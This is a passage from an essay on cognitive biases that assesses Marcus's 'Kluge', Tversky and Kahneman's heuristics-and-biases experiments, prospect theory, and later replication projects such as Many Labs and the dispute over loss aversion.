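Human forgetting follows the same type of curve. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the experimental study of memory, published measurements of how much effort he saved when relearning lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. On the power curve that Anderson and Schooler fitted to his data, he saved about 48 per cent after an hour, 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after a month. If the savings had decayed like a radioactive substance, they would have kept shrinking by a third every day,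 as they did on the first, and almost nothing would have been left after a month.

A more surprising match concerns spacing. People who study something twice do better on a test soon afterwards if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were further apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same reversal in how likely headline words were to appear again, using words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days. Two mentions in one week followed by a long silence usually mean that a story is over, while two mentions a month apart suggest a subject that keeps coming back. Speech and e-mail showed the same pattern. At the time, no theory of memory could account for practice, forgetting and spacing together.

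However, the curves match in shape but not in steepness. A tenfold increase in delay cuts the odds of needing an item by more than four-fifths in all three records, but it cut Ebbinghaus's savings by only about a quarter. Anderson and Schooler expected such a difference, because on their theory a power curve in need produces a power curve in performance, possibly with a different exponent. This is reasonable, but allowing different exponents makes the test easier to pass. They also leave open what mechanism produces the curves, and concede that someone could still attribute the match to coincidence. Even if the match isn't a coincidence, the curves don't show whether natural selection tuned human memory or each person's memory adjusts to its surroundings.

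The three records also have little to do with Marcus's better examples, because they measure only how often and how recently an item came up. When people forget where they parked, and perhaps when witnesses misremember, the trouble is that they mistake one memory for a similar one. Anderson's theory does allow for context, since a fact is more likely to be useful in situations like those in which it was useful before, but it is hard to see how slouching could be such a situation. Skydivers who forget to pull the ripcord are an even bigger problem for the theory. A falling skydiver is almost certain to need that memory and their life depends on it, so by Anderson's rule it should be the most available memory they have. If memory is what fails in those cases, rather than attention or nerve, Anderson's theory can't be used to defend the failure.

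### Belief and choice

Marcus argues that the faults of memory affect what we believe. Mirsky (2009), in *The human brain*, describes a demonstration from the start of Marcus's book. The reader memorises a short list of words, one of which is "adventuresome", and then reads about Donald, who has climbed Mount McKinley and driven in a demolition derby. Asked to sum Donald up in one word, most readers will probably choose "adventuresome". If the list had contained "reckless" instead, they would probably have described him less kindly. The list has nothing to do with Donald, but it makes a particular word easier to recall when describing him.

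In a similar experiment, researchers asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers to the two questions were related only when the question about dates came first. Health24 (2010) reports another of Marcus's examples, in which children aged three to five gave carrots, milk and apple juice higher ratings if they came in McDonald's packaging.

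Marcus also relies on confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already thinks, and on motivated reasoning, which he describes as working harder to find flaws in the other side's case than in one's own. In the discussion with readers, he used both to explain the American election of 2008. He said the country was in far worse shape than eight years earlier, yet fewer than 5 per cent of voters seemed likely to change their minds. This is weak evidence of irrationality, because people who disagree about taxes or abortion may have good reasons to go on voting as they did, and Marcus doesn't identify a normative standard they violated. Several of the laboratory studies cited in the book have also failed to replicate.

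Collins describes the chapter on choice as a series of well-known puzzles. In one, people choose differently between the same two medical programmes depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or deaths. Marcus's most telling example is the Christmas savings club, which keeps members' money out of reach until December. People join because they know they would otherwise spend it. The club is a kludge in the strict sense, since it compensates for weak self-control without curing it. But its members chose it deliberately, so it shows how people cope with a weakness rather than how evolution produced one.

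In a talk at Microsoft about his book *Kluge*, Marcus also asks why we throw good money after bad. Baliga and Ely treat this habit as a kludge that compensates for limited memory. They may be wrong, but they identify both a fault and its patch, which we couldn't learn from the error alone.

### Old reflexes and new deliberation

Marcus attributes many of these errors to a conflict between two systems, which Siegal (2008) describes in *Swirling synapses*. The reflexive system is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, while the deliberative system is slow and considers the facts. A commuter who sets off for the dentist but turns towards the office out of habit is driving by reflex, and needs deliberation to notice the mistake and plan a way back. Daniel Kahneman made the same distinction famous as System 1 and System 2.

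Marcus thinks the reflexive system is ancestral and the deliberative one is the "latest in evolutionary technology". We go wrong when the older system overwhelms the newer. Mirsky's example is a slice of cheesecake. Deliberation favours losing weight in the long run, but reflex favours eating the cake now, in case those 800 calories are the last for some time.

To call the mind's arrangement a kludge, Marcus has to show that its two systems fit together badly because one evolved long before the other. Having two systems that sometimes disagree is not in itself bad design. Carmakers, for example, deliberately add automatic emergency braking, which reacts faster than the human driver.

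Marcus's history of the brain, in Mirsky's summary, begins with a hindbrain that has kept our ancestors breathing and balanced for half a billion years. Evolution then added a midbrain on top of it for sight and hearing, and finally a forebrain for language and decisions. The neuroscientist Paul MacLean had popularised a more extreme picture. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, he divided the brain into three "complexes" from successive stages of evolution, each with its own intelligence and memory. One was the reptilian complex, which included the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. But the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, long before reptiles existed.

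The objection applies to the milder picture as well. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) complain that many psychologists still hold, and repeat in introductory textbooks, two beliefs that neurobiologists gave up long ago: that evolution added newer brain structures over older ones, and that these additions brought the more complex abilities, such as language and flexible behaviour. But fish also have a hindbrain, a midbrain and a forebrain. Vertebrates differ mostly in how large these parts are, how they are divided up and how they connect.

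Some parts of the human brain grew much more than others during evolution. Chin, Chang and Holmes (2022) note that the largest expansion was in the association cortex, the areas that combine information rather than handling a single sense or movement. They also stress that evolution has modified every neural system, in humans and in other primates. The newer parts were therefore not added to an older brain that had stopped changing.

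Marcus can give up the layers without giving up path dependence, which requires only small changes to existing parts. He can also keep the observation that quick reactions and slow reasoning often conflict, since it is based on behaviour. The two may still fit badly, perhaps because the association cortex grew too fast for the rest of the brain to adjust. But he can no longer infer a bad fit from the age of the parts. If evolution reworked the whole brain together, the so-called reflexive parts had as much time to adapt as the deliberative ones. Collins finds little in the book to replace that inference. Most chapters end with the claim that deliberation was bolted onto reflex, and Marcus sometimes mentions a structure such as the amygdala but seldom shows how it causes the behaviour.

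### From an error to a kludge

Reviewers generally found the book more enjoyable than convincing. *Disassembling the Mind?* (2010) praises it as clear and well organised but says that "logically speaking it does not work". The reviewer at Mind Hacks, who admires Marcus's research, found it "glib and unconvincing". Neuroanthropology's *Review of Marcus’ ‘Kluge’* quotes Annie Murphy Paul's complaint in the New York Times that Marcus had argued against a straw man, an infallible human mind.

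Paul's complaint is a little unfair. When readers asked Marcus who believes the mind is optimal, he named economists with their "rational man", psychologists who treat people as Bayesian optimisers, and admirers of evolution who forget its failures. Anderson and Schooler set out to see whether human memory behaves optimally, so Marcus did have real opponents. But they think memory does as well as it can for a given amount of effort, not that it is infallible, so showing that it makes mistakes doesn't refute them.

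Collins makes the fullest case against the book. He has some sympathy with its thesis, but thinks Marcus moves too quickly from "this produces errors" to "this is a kluge" without considering whether the trait is an adaptation, a trade-off or a case of evolutionary mismatch. When Marcus does consider an adaptive explanation, he tends to pick a weak one. On mental illness, for example, he dismisses the idea that schizophrenia survived because visions helped tribal shamans, but barely discusses the rest of a large literature. Siegal similarly objects that Marcus counts ambiguity in language as an imperfection, even though most of our jokes depend on it.

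Collins's other objection is that Marcus measures the mind largely against what he thinks he could build with a computer, without considering how much storage a perfect memory would need or how long it would take to search. Such a memory might also interfere with learning. Collins cites a 1993 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network on sentences. With a long memory from the start, the network failed to learn the grammar. When Elman made it forget everything after a few words and then gradually lengthened its memory, it succeeded. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks and found no advantage in starting small, so Elman's result is weak evidence. Still, Marcus should give readers some estimate of the drawbacks of a better memory. He returned to the subject in 2020, in a commentary with the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

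Some of Marcus's evidence doesn't depend on comparing the brain with a perfect one. Phillip Guddemi, an anthropologist who joined the online discussion, distinguished failures to meet someone's ideal of rationality from failures that are bad for any purpose a person might have. The voters who kept their opinions may belong to the first group. A witness who sincerely identifies the wrong man belongs to the second, and so does anyone whose opinion of a stranger depends on a word list. To see these last two as failures, we only need to imagine a brain that keeps similar memories a little further apart, not one with unlimited storage.

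The overlap that makes one morning's parking hard to tell from another's also helps a driver learn what usually happens in car parks, such as which levels fill up first. Separating the memories might weaken that learning, in which case the confusion is a trade-off. It counts as a kludge only if people confuse their memories more than the learning requires, and even a long list of errors can't show that.

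## The experiments on heuristics and biases

Marcus took many of his examples from research that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began around 1970. Psychologists call it the heuristics-and-biases programme because researchers infer mental shortcuts from people's systematic errors. The experiments are good evidence that people use shortcuts, but they are evidence of a badly designed brain only if we add several premises that Tversky and Kahneman didn't supply.

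### From an error to a shortcut

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) illustrates the logic of the programme with a comparison to eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, because the more distant objects in any one scene look blurrier. But it makes a mountain seem too far away in haze and too close on a clear day. If people were just careless, they would guess both too high and too low in all weathers. Since their errors change with the weather in this way, they must be relying on sharpness.

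In experiments on judgment, researchers choose a normative standard, usually probability theory, and think of a shortcut that people may be using instead. They then write a problem for which the two give different answers, and check whether people err in the direction the shortcut would lead them. Often a probability estimate cannot be checked by measurement, because two people who know different things can reasonably give different figures. Many of the experiments therefore test only whether someone's answers are consistent, or whether they change when a relevant fact changes.

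### Judging by resemblance

Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail. Is he more likely to be a librarian or a farmer? The question is about probability, but people seem to answer an easier one about how closely Steve resembles a typical librarian or farmer. Tversky and Kahneman call this the representativeness heuristic. Resemblance is a useful clue, but it doesn't reflect how common each occupation is. Farmers far outnumber librarians, so many shy, tidy men are farmers.

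To test this, the two psychologists gave people short descriptions of individuals, supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers. They told one group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group the reverse. Both groups then estimated the chance that each description was of an engineer.

The right way to combine the two kinds of information is *Bayesian inference*, the use of Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a description fits engineers twice as often as lawyers. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers in the pool, the odds that it describes an engineer are 70/30 × 2, a probability of about 82 per cent. With 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, they are 30/70 × 2, or about 46 per cent. Whatever the description, the odds should be 5.44 times as high in the first group as in the second.

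The two groups gave practically the same answers. One description, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, and both groups put his chance of being an engineer at 50 per cent. With no description at all, the groups correctly answered 70 and 30 per cent respectively. So people understood the proportions but stopped using them when given a description of a person, even an uninformative one.

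The best-known problem of this kind concerns a taxi. In a certain city 85 per cent of the taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue. One of them is in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was blue. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time in such conditions. What is the probability that the taxi was blue? The most common answer is 80 per cent, which ignores how rare blue taxis are. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

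(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

Out of 100 taxis, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. The taxi is therefore more likely to have been green, even though the witness said it was blue.

Doctors make the same mistake with medical tests. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) describes a problem that researchers gave to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in the 1970s. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and 5 per cent of healthy people test positive for it. The researchers asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. About 50 healthy people in every 1,000 will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the group came close to that, while 45 per cent said 95 per cent.

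Resemblance also does not depend on sample size. Suppose a town has two hospitals, one delivering about 45 babies a day and the other about 15. Of 95 undergraduates who answered which would have more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys, 53 said the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly. A day with 60 per cent boys looks equally typical of either hospital. But small samples stray from the average more often, so the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25.

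### The Linda problem

Mistakes on the Linda problem may be harder to excuse than mistakes on the hospital and taxi problems, because it takes no arithmetic. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85 per cent of them.

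It cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, the probability of two things both being true can't exceed the probability of either one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If 10 of every 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 10 of the 100 can be feminist bank tellers. The students' answer breaks the rule whatever the true figure is. Psychologists now call this error the conjunction fallacy.

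Judging probability by resemblance would again produce this error. A separate group of 88 students ranked eight descriptions by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85 per cent placed "feminist bank teller" below "feminist" but above "bank teller". Other students ranked the same descriptions by probability, and their average ranks were almost identical to those of the first group, with a correlation of 0.98.

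Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule out the possibility that students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". That reading is natural when the two options appear side by side, and it would make the popular answer sensible. When 119 students rated each statement separately on a scale from 1 to 9, 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When the plain option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57 per cent of 75 students made the error. When another 60 could bet on one of the statements for a $10 prize, 56 per cent chose the wrong one.

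The drop from over 80 per cent to under 60 suggests that misreading may account for some of the original answers, but more than half the students still made the error. Misreading is less likely to explain the results of an experiment in which doctors ranked the symptoms that a patient might have by likelihood. On average, 91 per cent of them rated an unusual symptom as less likely than the same symptom combined with a typical one. Afterwards, 60 of the 62 doctors who were asked said that they had understood each symptom to be one of possibly several. Tversky and Kahneman reduced errors much more by rewording a question about heart attacks. When they asked for a number of people out of 100 instead of a percentage, the error rate fell from 65 to 25 per cent, a result that later critics of the programme emphasised.

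### Judging by ease of recall or from a starting number

When people estimate how common something is, they often go by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman call this the availability heuristic. It is a sensible method if Anderson and Schooler are right that what comes up most often is easiest to remember. It goes wrong when something is easy to recall for another reason. Most people think more English words begin with *k* than have *k* as their third letter. The reverse is true, but we can recall words by their first letter much more easily than by their third.

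The same thing happens with examples that people have to construct. A group of ten people can form 45 different committees of two and also 45 committees of eight, because each choice of two members leaves a different eight. But small committees are easier to imagine, and people's median guesses were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight.

People use anchoring, the third heuristic in the 1974 article, to estimate quantities. They start from a number already at hand and adjust it up or down. They usually adjust too little, so the estimate stays too close to the starting number.

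In a well-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who started from 10 and 45 per cent among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

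People can also produce the anchor themselves. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those shown 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those shown the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. Samuels and colleagues reasonably say that an error made in five seconds shouldn't worry us about human rationality. They find the wheel of fortune result more disturbing, because people must have known that the number had nothing to do with Africa.

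### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman also studied choices, which are usually judged by whether a person's preferences are consistent. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die for certain and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

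The two groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die. The wording changed only what people compared the outcomes with. In the first version, they compared them with everyone dying, so survivors counted as a gain. In the second, they compared them with nobody dying, so deaths counted as a loss.

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) had already proposed an explanation for choices like these. In economists' standard account, a person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Prospect theory alters both the value and the weight. A gamble that yields *x* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, is worth *w*(*p*) × *v*(*x*), where *w*(*p*) is the weight the person gives to the probability and *v*(*x*) is the value they give to the outcome.

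The value function, *v*, measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the present situation. It flattens in both directions, so the difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting function, *w*, gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

The original theory described only the shapes of these curves. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students. The value function was

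*v*(*x*) = *x*<sup>0.88</sup> for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 (−*x*)<sup>0.88</sup> for losses,

so losing a sum counted 2.25 times as much as winning it. Asked about a gamble with even chances, the students typically wanted a possible gain of $202 before they would risk losing $100. The weighting function was

*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>,

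where γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these figures, a 5 per cent chance of winning counts as about 13 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance as only about 79 per cent.

The formulas come from choices about money, but they also predict the switch in the disease problem. On a scale where saving all 600 people is worth 1, saving 200 for certain is worth 0.38 and the gamble is worth 0.34. On a scale where losing all 600 counts as 1, the certain loss of 400 counts as 0.70 and the gamble as 0.56, so the gamble looks less bad.

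The two curves together produce a fourfold pattern of attitudes to risk. The table shows the sum that the students typically treated as equal in value to each gamble, alongside the gamble's average result.

| Gamble | Average result | Treated as equal to | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | win $5 | winning $14 | seeks risk |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | win $95 | winning $78 | avoids risk |
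| 5% chance of losing $100 | lose $5 | losing $8 | avoids risk |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | lose $95 | losing $84 | seeks risk |

The same person may therefore buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes. The formulas fit the table fairly well, giving $10, $77, $8 and $83. But prospect theory describes what people choose without explaining why a brain would have curves of this shape, so it can't show whether the curves are a defect.

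### What Tversky and Kahneman concluded

In the 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general but said they could lead to severe errors. They also thought training offered only limited protection. Researchers with statistical expertise avoided elementary mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a long run of red, but made similar mistakes in less obvious problems.

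Tversky and Kahneman said very little about evolution. They explained the availability heuristic by saying that a lifetime of experience has taught us that common things are easier to recall. They were more puzzled that experience doesn't also teach people statistics, and suggested that we seldom sort our experiences in a way that would reveal the rules. For example, average word length varies more from line to line in a book than from page to page, which illustrates the effect of sample size, but hardly any readers compare lines and pages in this way.

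Tversky and Kahneman returned to the comparison with eyesight in 1983. Psychologists study visual illusions to find out how normal vision works, and the two argued that studying errors of judgment "neither assumes nor entails that people are perceptually or cognitively inept". They also pointed out that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the results couldn't show how often people make such errors in everyday life.

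However, they rejected the idea that each of us has a consistent set of beliefs, disturbed only by occasional mistakes. They thought that the same processes produce our good and bad judgments, and that the inconsistency in our beliefs is "more than skin deep".

### From bias to bad design

Other writers concluded from the experiments that ordinary people lack the underlying ability to reason correctly about many kinds of problem. Samuels and colleagues call this the pessimistic interpretation. Marcus then added evolution to the argument in *Kluge*, treating some of the same errors as signs of a badly assembled brain.

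The experiments alone don't establish even the pessimistic interpretation, which relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar but has failed to apply it. Similarly, a person might know how to reason about probability and slip up when tired or distracted. The pessimist has to show that the errors aren't slips of this sort. He also has to assume that logic, probability theory and decision theory set the right standard for human reasoning, and that people were trying to answer the question the experimenter had in mind. Samuels and colleagues state that the results by themselves entail nothing about the mechanisms behind them.

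Even if the pessimist is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that the brain is a kludge. Hardly anyone can do long division without lessons, and we don't usually blame the design of the brain for that. To show that a missing ability is due to bad design, one must also show that the errors do harm outside the laboratory and, as with the craving for sugar, that a better design was possible and worth its drawbacks. The Linda problem shows none of this. Judging people by resemblance may lead to a wrong answer about bank tellers and still be the best quick way to guess what a stranger is like.

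The inference from bias to kludge is strongest for anchoring, because it is hard to see what anyone gains by letting a wheel of fortune influence an estimate. But the numbers other people mention are usually relevant, and a brain that had to check each one before using it would be slower. Someone would have to measure both the errors anchoring causes and the time it saves to know whether it does more good than harm.

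### Who avoids the errors?

Some people get these problems right, which averages don't show. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used such differences between people to test several explanations that would excuse the errors. If the errors were only momentary slips, an error on one task should not predict an error on another. One of their tasks was to judge whether "whales walk" follows from the premises that all mammals walk and whales are mammals. It does follow, although whales don't walk. Another was to weigh a friend's emotional story about a car against a large survey of owners. In two of their studies, people who did badly on one reasoning task tended to do badly on others, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between scores, so slips can't be the whole explanation.

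Another excuse is that the right answer takes more mental capacity than many people have. If so, people with higher scores on intelligence or aptitude tests should make fewer errors. On some tasks they do, including the one about whales and the usual version of the Linda problem. But on the taxicab problem, Stanovich and West found that students who used the proportion of blue taxis had no higher aptitude scores than those who ignored it. They think such a result may mean that the experimenter has applied the wrong standard, or that able people have understood the problem differently. In their later experiments, which showed each student only one version of a problem, anchoring and framing were about as strong among students with high scores as among the rest.

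Overall, intelligence correlates only weakly with performance on reasoning tasks. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlations at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for a range of tasks, so differences in intelligence account for only about 4 to 12 per cent of the differences in scores. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, also report that rationality and intelligence are correlated, and ask whether they are separate abilities.

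These findings count against the idea that the errors are inevitable. People who solve the Linda problem have the same kind of brain and evolutionary history as everyone else, so that history can't make the error unavoidable. But the error may be unavoidable in practice for someone who lacks the capacity to solve the problem, and it would be odd to call that person irrational for failing to do what he or she can't. On problems where ability makes no difference, greater capacity alone evidently doesn't prevent the error, though training or a clearer question might.

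Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest how training helps. When students rated both key statements about Linda, 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82 per cent of untrained students. But when each person judged only one of the two statements, and so could not compare them, the trained and untrained groups gave similar answers. The courses had apparently left the students' intuitions about Linda unchanged but taught them a rule for overriding them, which they could use only when they noticed that it applied.

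## Which of the biases replicate

A bias can be evidence about the brain's design only if it exists. Tversky and Kahneman often relied on groups of a hundred or so students, and many later psychologists used far fewer people. Since about 2010, researchers have repeated many of the famous experiments with thousands of participants. Some biases were as strong as first reported, but others were much weaker or may not exist. In one well-known case, the supposed error in people's judgment came largely from the psychologists' statistics.

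### How a weak result becomes famous

Psychology's replication problem became public in 2011, when the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Independent teams repeated the experiments and did not find the effect. According to *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, many researchers wondered how such findings had been published, and blamed the freedom scientists have in designing and analysing a study.

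One cause is publication bias, the preference of journals and authors for positive results. Suppose a bias is real but small, moving the average answer by 0.2 standard deviations (*d* = 0.2). In an experiment that compares two groups of 20 people, chance differences between the groups are large, so the result will be statistically significant only if the measured *d* exceeds about 0.64. About 9 per cent of such experiments will reach that level by luck. If journals print only those, every published estimate will be more than three times the true effect.

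Flexible analysis can produce a spurious effect. When no real effect exists, the usual significance test gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time, so a researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one "worked" will find something 23 per cent of the time. To prevent this, researchers now often preregister a study, publishing their plan of analysis before they collect the data. In a Registered Report, a journal also agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

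### Anchoring and framing

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), the first of the large projects known as Many Labs, repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) then repeated 28 more findings in preregistered studies with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Each person took part in about half of the studies. The table gives some results from both projects.

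| Finding | Original *d* | New *d* | Year of repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 2014 |
| Lives saved or lives lost | 1.13 | 0.60 | 2014 |
| Gambler's fallacy about past dice rolls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 2014 |
| Sunk cost, paid or free ticket | 0.23 | 0.27 | 2014 |
| Cheaper gift seems more generous | 0.69 | 0.78 | 2018 |
| Number in a product's name | 0.30 | 0.04 | 2018 |
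| American flag makes people conservative | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2014 |
| Banknotes make people defend the system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 2014 |
| Copying out a misdeed makes soap appealing | 1.02 | 0.00 | 2018 |

Anchoring is about as well established as any finding in psychology. Participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low before estimating the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest, the distance from San Francisco to New York or the number of babies born in America each day. The anchor pulled estimates towards it on all four questions in all 36 samples. The replication effects look larger than the original one partly because the original researchers calculated theirs differently, so the comparison shows that anchoring is real but not that the effect has grown.

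However, neither project repeated the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which people could see that the anchor was irrelevant. The nearest thing to a random anchor was a test in which people predicted what share of a new phone's sales would be in their own region. The original experimenters had found that people predicted a larger share for a phone called the P97 than for one called the P17. In the 2018 project, with 6,826 people, the name made practically no difference. So people give too much weight to a number they have been asked to consider, but there is little evidence that merely seeing a number sways them.

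The framing effect is also real, though smaller than in 1981. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the wording changed the share of students who chose the certain programme by 50 percentage points. The 2014 repeat, with 6,271 people, found a *d* of 0.60, which corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 points. The 2018 project found a similar decline for another of their problems, in which a shopper can save $5 by going to a branch 20 minutes away. In the original experiment, 68 per cent would make the trip if the saving was on a $15 item, but 29 per cent if it was on a $125 item. With updated prices and 7,228 people, the figures were 49 and 32 per cent.

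The sunk cost effect also replicated. People who imagined having paid for a ticket to a football game on a freezing day were somewhat more willing to go than people who imagined getting the ticket free. The effect size was *d* = 0.27, which means that the average person in the paid group was keener to go than about 61 per cent of the free group. The habit that Baliga and Ely explain as a kludge for memory is therefore real, but fairly mild, at least for football tickets.

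These successes don't mean that most published biases are real. In the 2018 project, only 15 of the 28 findings replicated, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15. *Psychology, replication & beyond* compares several projects and finds success rates from 30 to 77 per cent. The first Many Labs project had the highest rate, and its organisers had included some effects they knew others had already replicated. A project's success rate depends on which effects it tests, so these rates don't measure what proportion of all biases are real.

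### Linda and other early problems

The Linda problem has held up in a stricter test. In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman ran an experiment together because they disagreed about it. Hertwig thought that the error would mostly disappear if people estimated how many women out of 100 fit each description, and that much of the remaining error came from how people read the word "and". For example, a host who invites "friends and colleagues" isn't inviting only people who are both.

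Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), repeated that experiment with 1,032 people. They again found the error for Linda, and it persisted when they asked for numbers of people and when they allowed for the ambiguity of "and". But they found no error for a second character, James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a public database of replications, therefore records the outcome as mixed.

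James's case illustrates a weakness of most replications, which is that they test only one version of a story. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, credit the first Many Labs project with showing that many published effects are real, but urge researchers to test several versions. If a thousand people misjudge Linda, that is strong evidence about her story, but to find out how often people misjudge conjunctions in general, researchers would have to write many such characters and see how many lead people to make the same error.

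Registered Reports from 2025 give a similar picture of some other classic findings:

- Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated 17 problems about the way people sort money into separate mental accounts, as though a dollar in one were worth more than a dollar in another. With 1,007 Americans, they found support for 11 of the 17, mixed support for three and none for the other three.
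- Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, tested whether people make worse decisions to avoid seeming wasteful. With 659 people, two of three scenarios worked, but more weakly than before. On scales where zero means no effect, one fell from 0.43 to 0.26 and the other from 0.23 to 0.09. The third fell from 0.27 to 0.03.
- *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* concerns how the wording of a question divides up the possibilities. People may give Sunday a one in two chance of being the week's hottest day if they think of it as "Sunday or not Sunday", and one in seven if they think of it as one day among seven. Most of the original results held, generally in a weaker form.

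The evidence for prospect theory has also held up well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave people in 19 countries the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Most of the original patterns of choice appeared again, though some were weaker. These patterns do not all depend on the theory's best-known claim, that losses count for more than gains.

### The dispute over loss aversion

Economists call the multiplier for losses lambda (λ). Tversky and Kahneman had estimated it at 2.25. If λ is 1, gains and losses count equally. According to *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness*, a 2026 review, the evidence still supports a λ of about 2, and one meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) gives a range of 1.8 to 2.1.

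David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses have no general tendency to outweigh gains. They thought psychologists had mistaken other things, such as a preference for the status quo, for loss aversion. Their critics replied that the effect is real but varies with the person and the stakes. An average showing that losses weigh twice as much as gains can't settle this dispute, because it might come from something constant in people or from the kinds of bets that experimenters offer.

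*Losing my loss aversion* suggests that loss aversion depends heavily on the range of bets people are offered. In one condition the possible gains covered a wide range and the possible losses a narrow one, and in the other the ranges were reversed. With the wide range of gains, about three-quarters of the participants were loss-averse, and the median multiplier on losses in the first session was 1.54 for larger sums and 1.34 for smaller ones. With the wide range of losses, the corresponding medians were 0.94 and 0.77, so most people gave gains more weight than losses. Most people in the first condition turned down an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, while most in the second accepted it.

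One explanation is that people judge a sum by comparing it with the others they have just seen. If gains run up to $40 and losses only up to $20, $15 seems fairly small as a gain but fairly large as a loss. Experimenters who want people to accept some of their bets have good reason to offer larger gains than losses, and this may have pushed up the average λ.

Loss aversion is also hard to measure, because someone who rejects most bets may hate losing or may just dislike betting. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* explains that a task in which people only accept or reject bets can't reliably separate the two, since a higher λ and a general reluctance to bet have almost the same effect on the answers. The paper is part of a dispute, and the other side found no significant change in λ when it compared only the gambles that every participant had seen.

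People in ordinary experiments often act as if losses count about twice as much as equal gains, but brains probably don't all contain a fixed multiplier of 2. This is equally awkward for explanations of loss aversion as an evolved trait and for claims that it is a built-in defect.

### Nudges after correction

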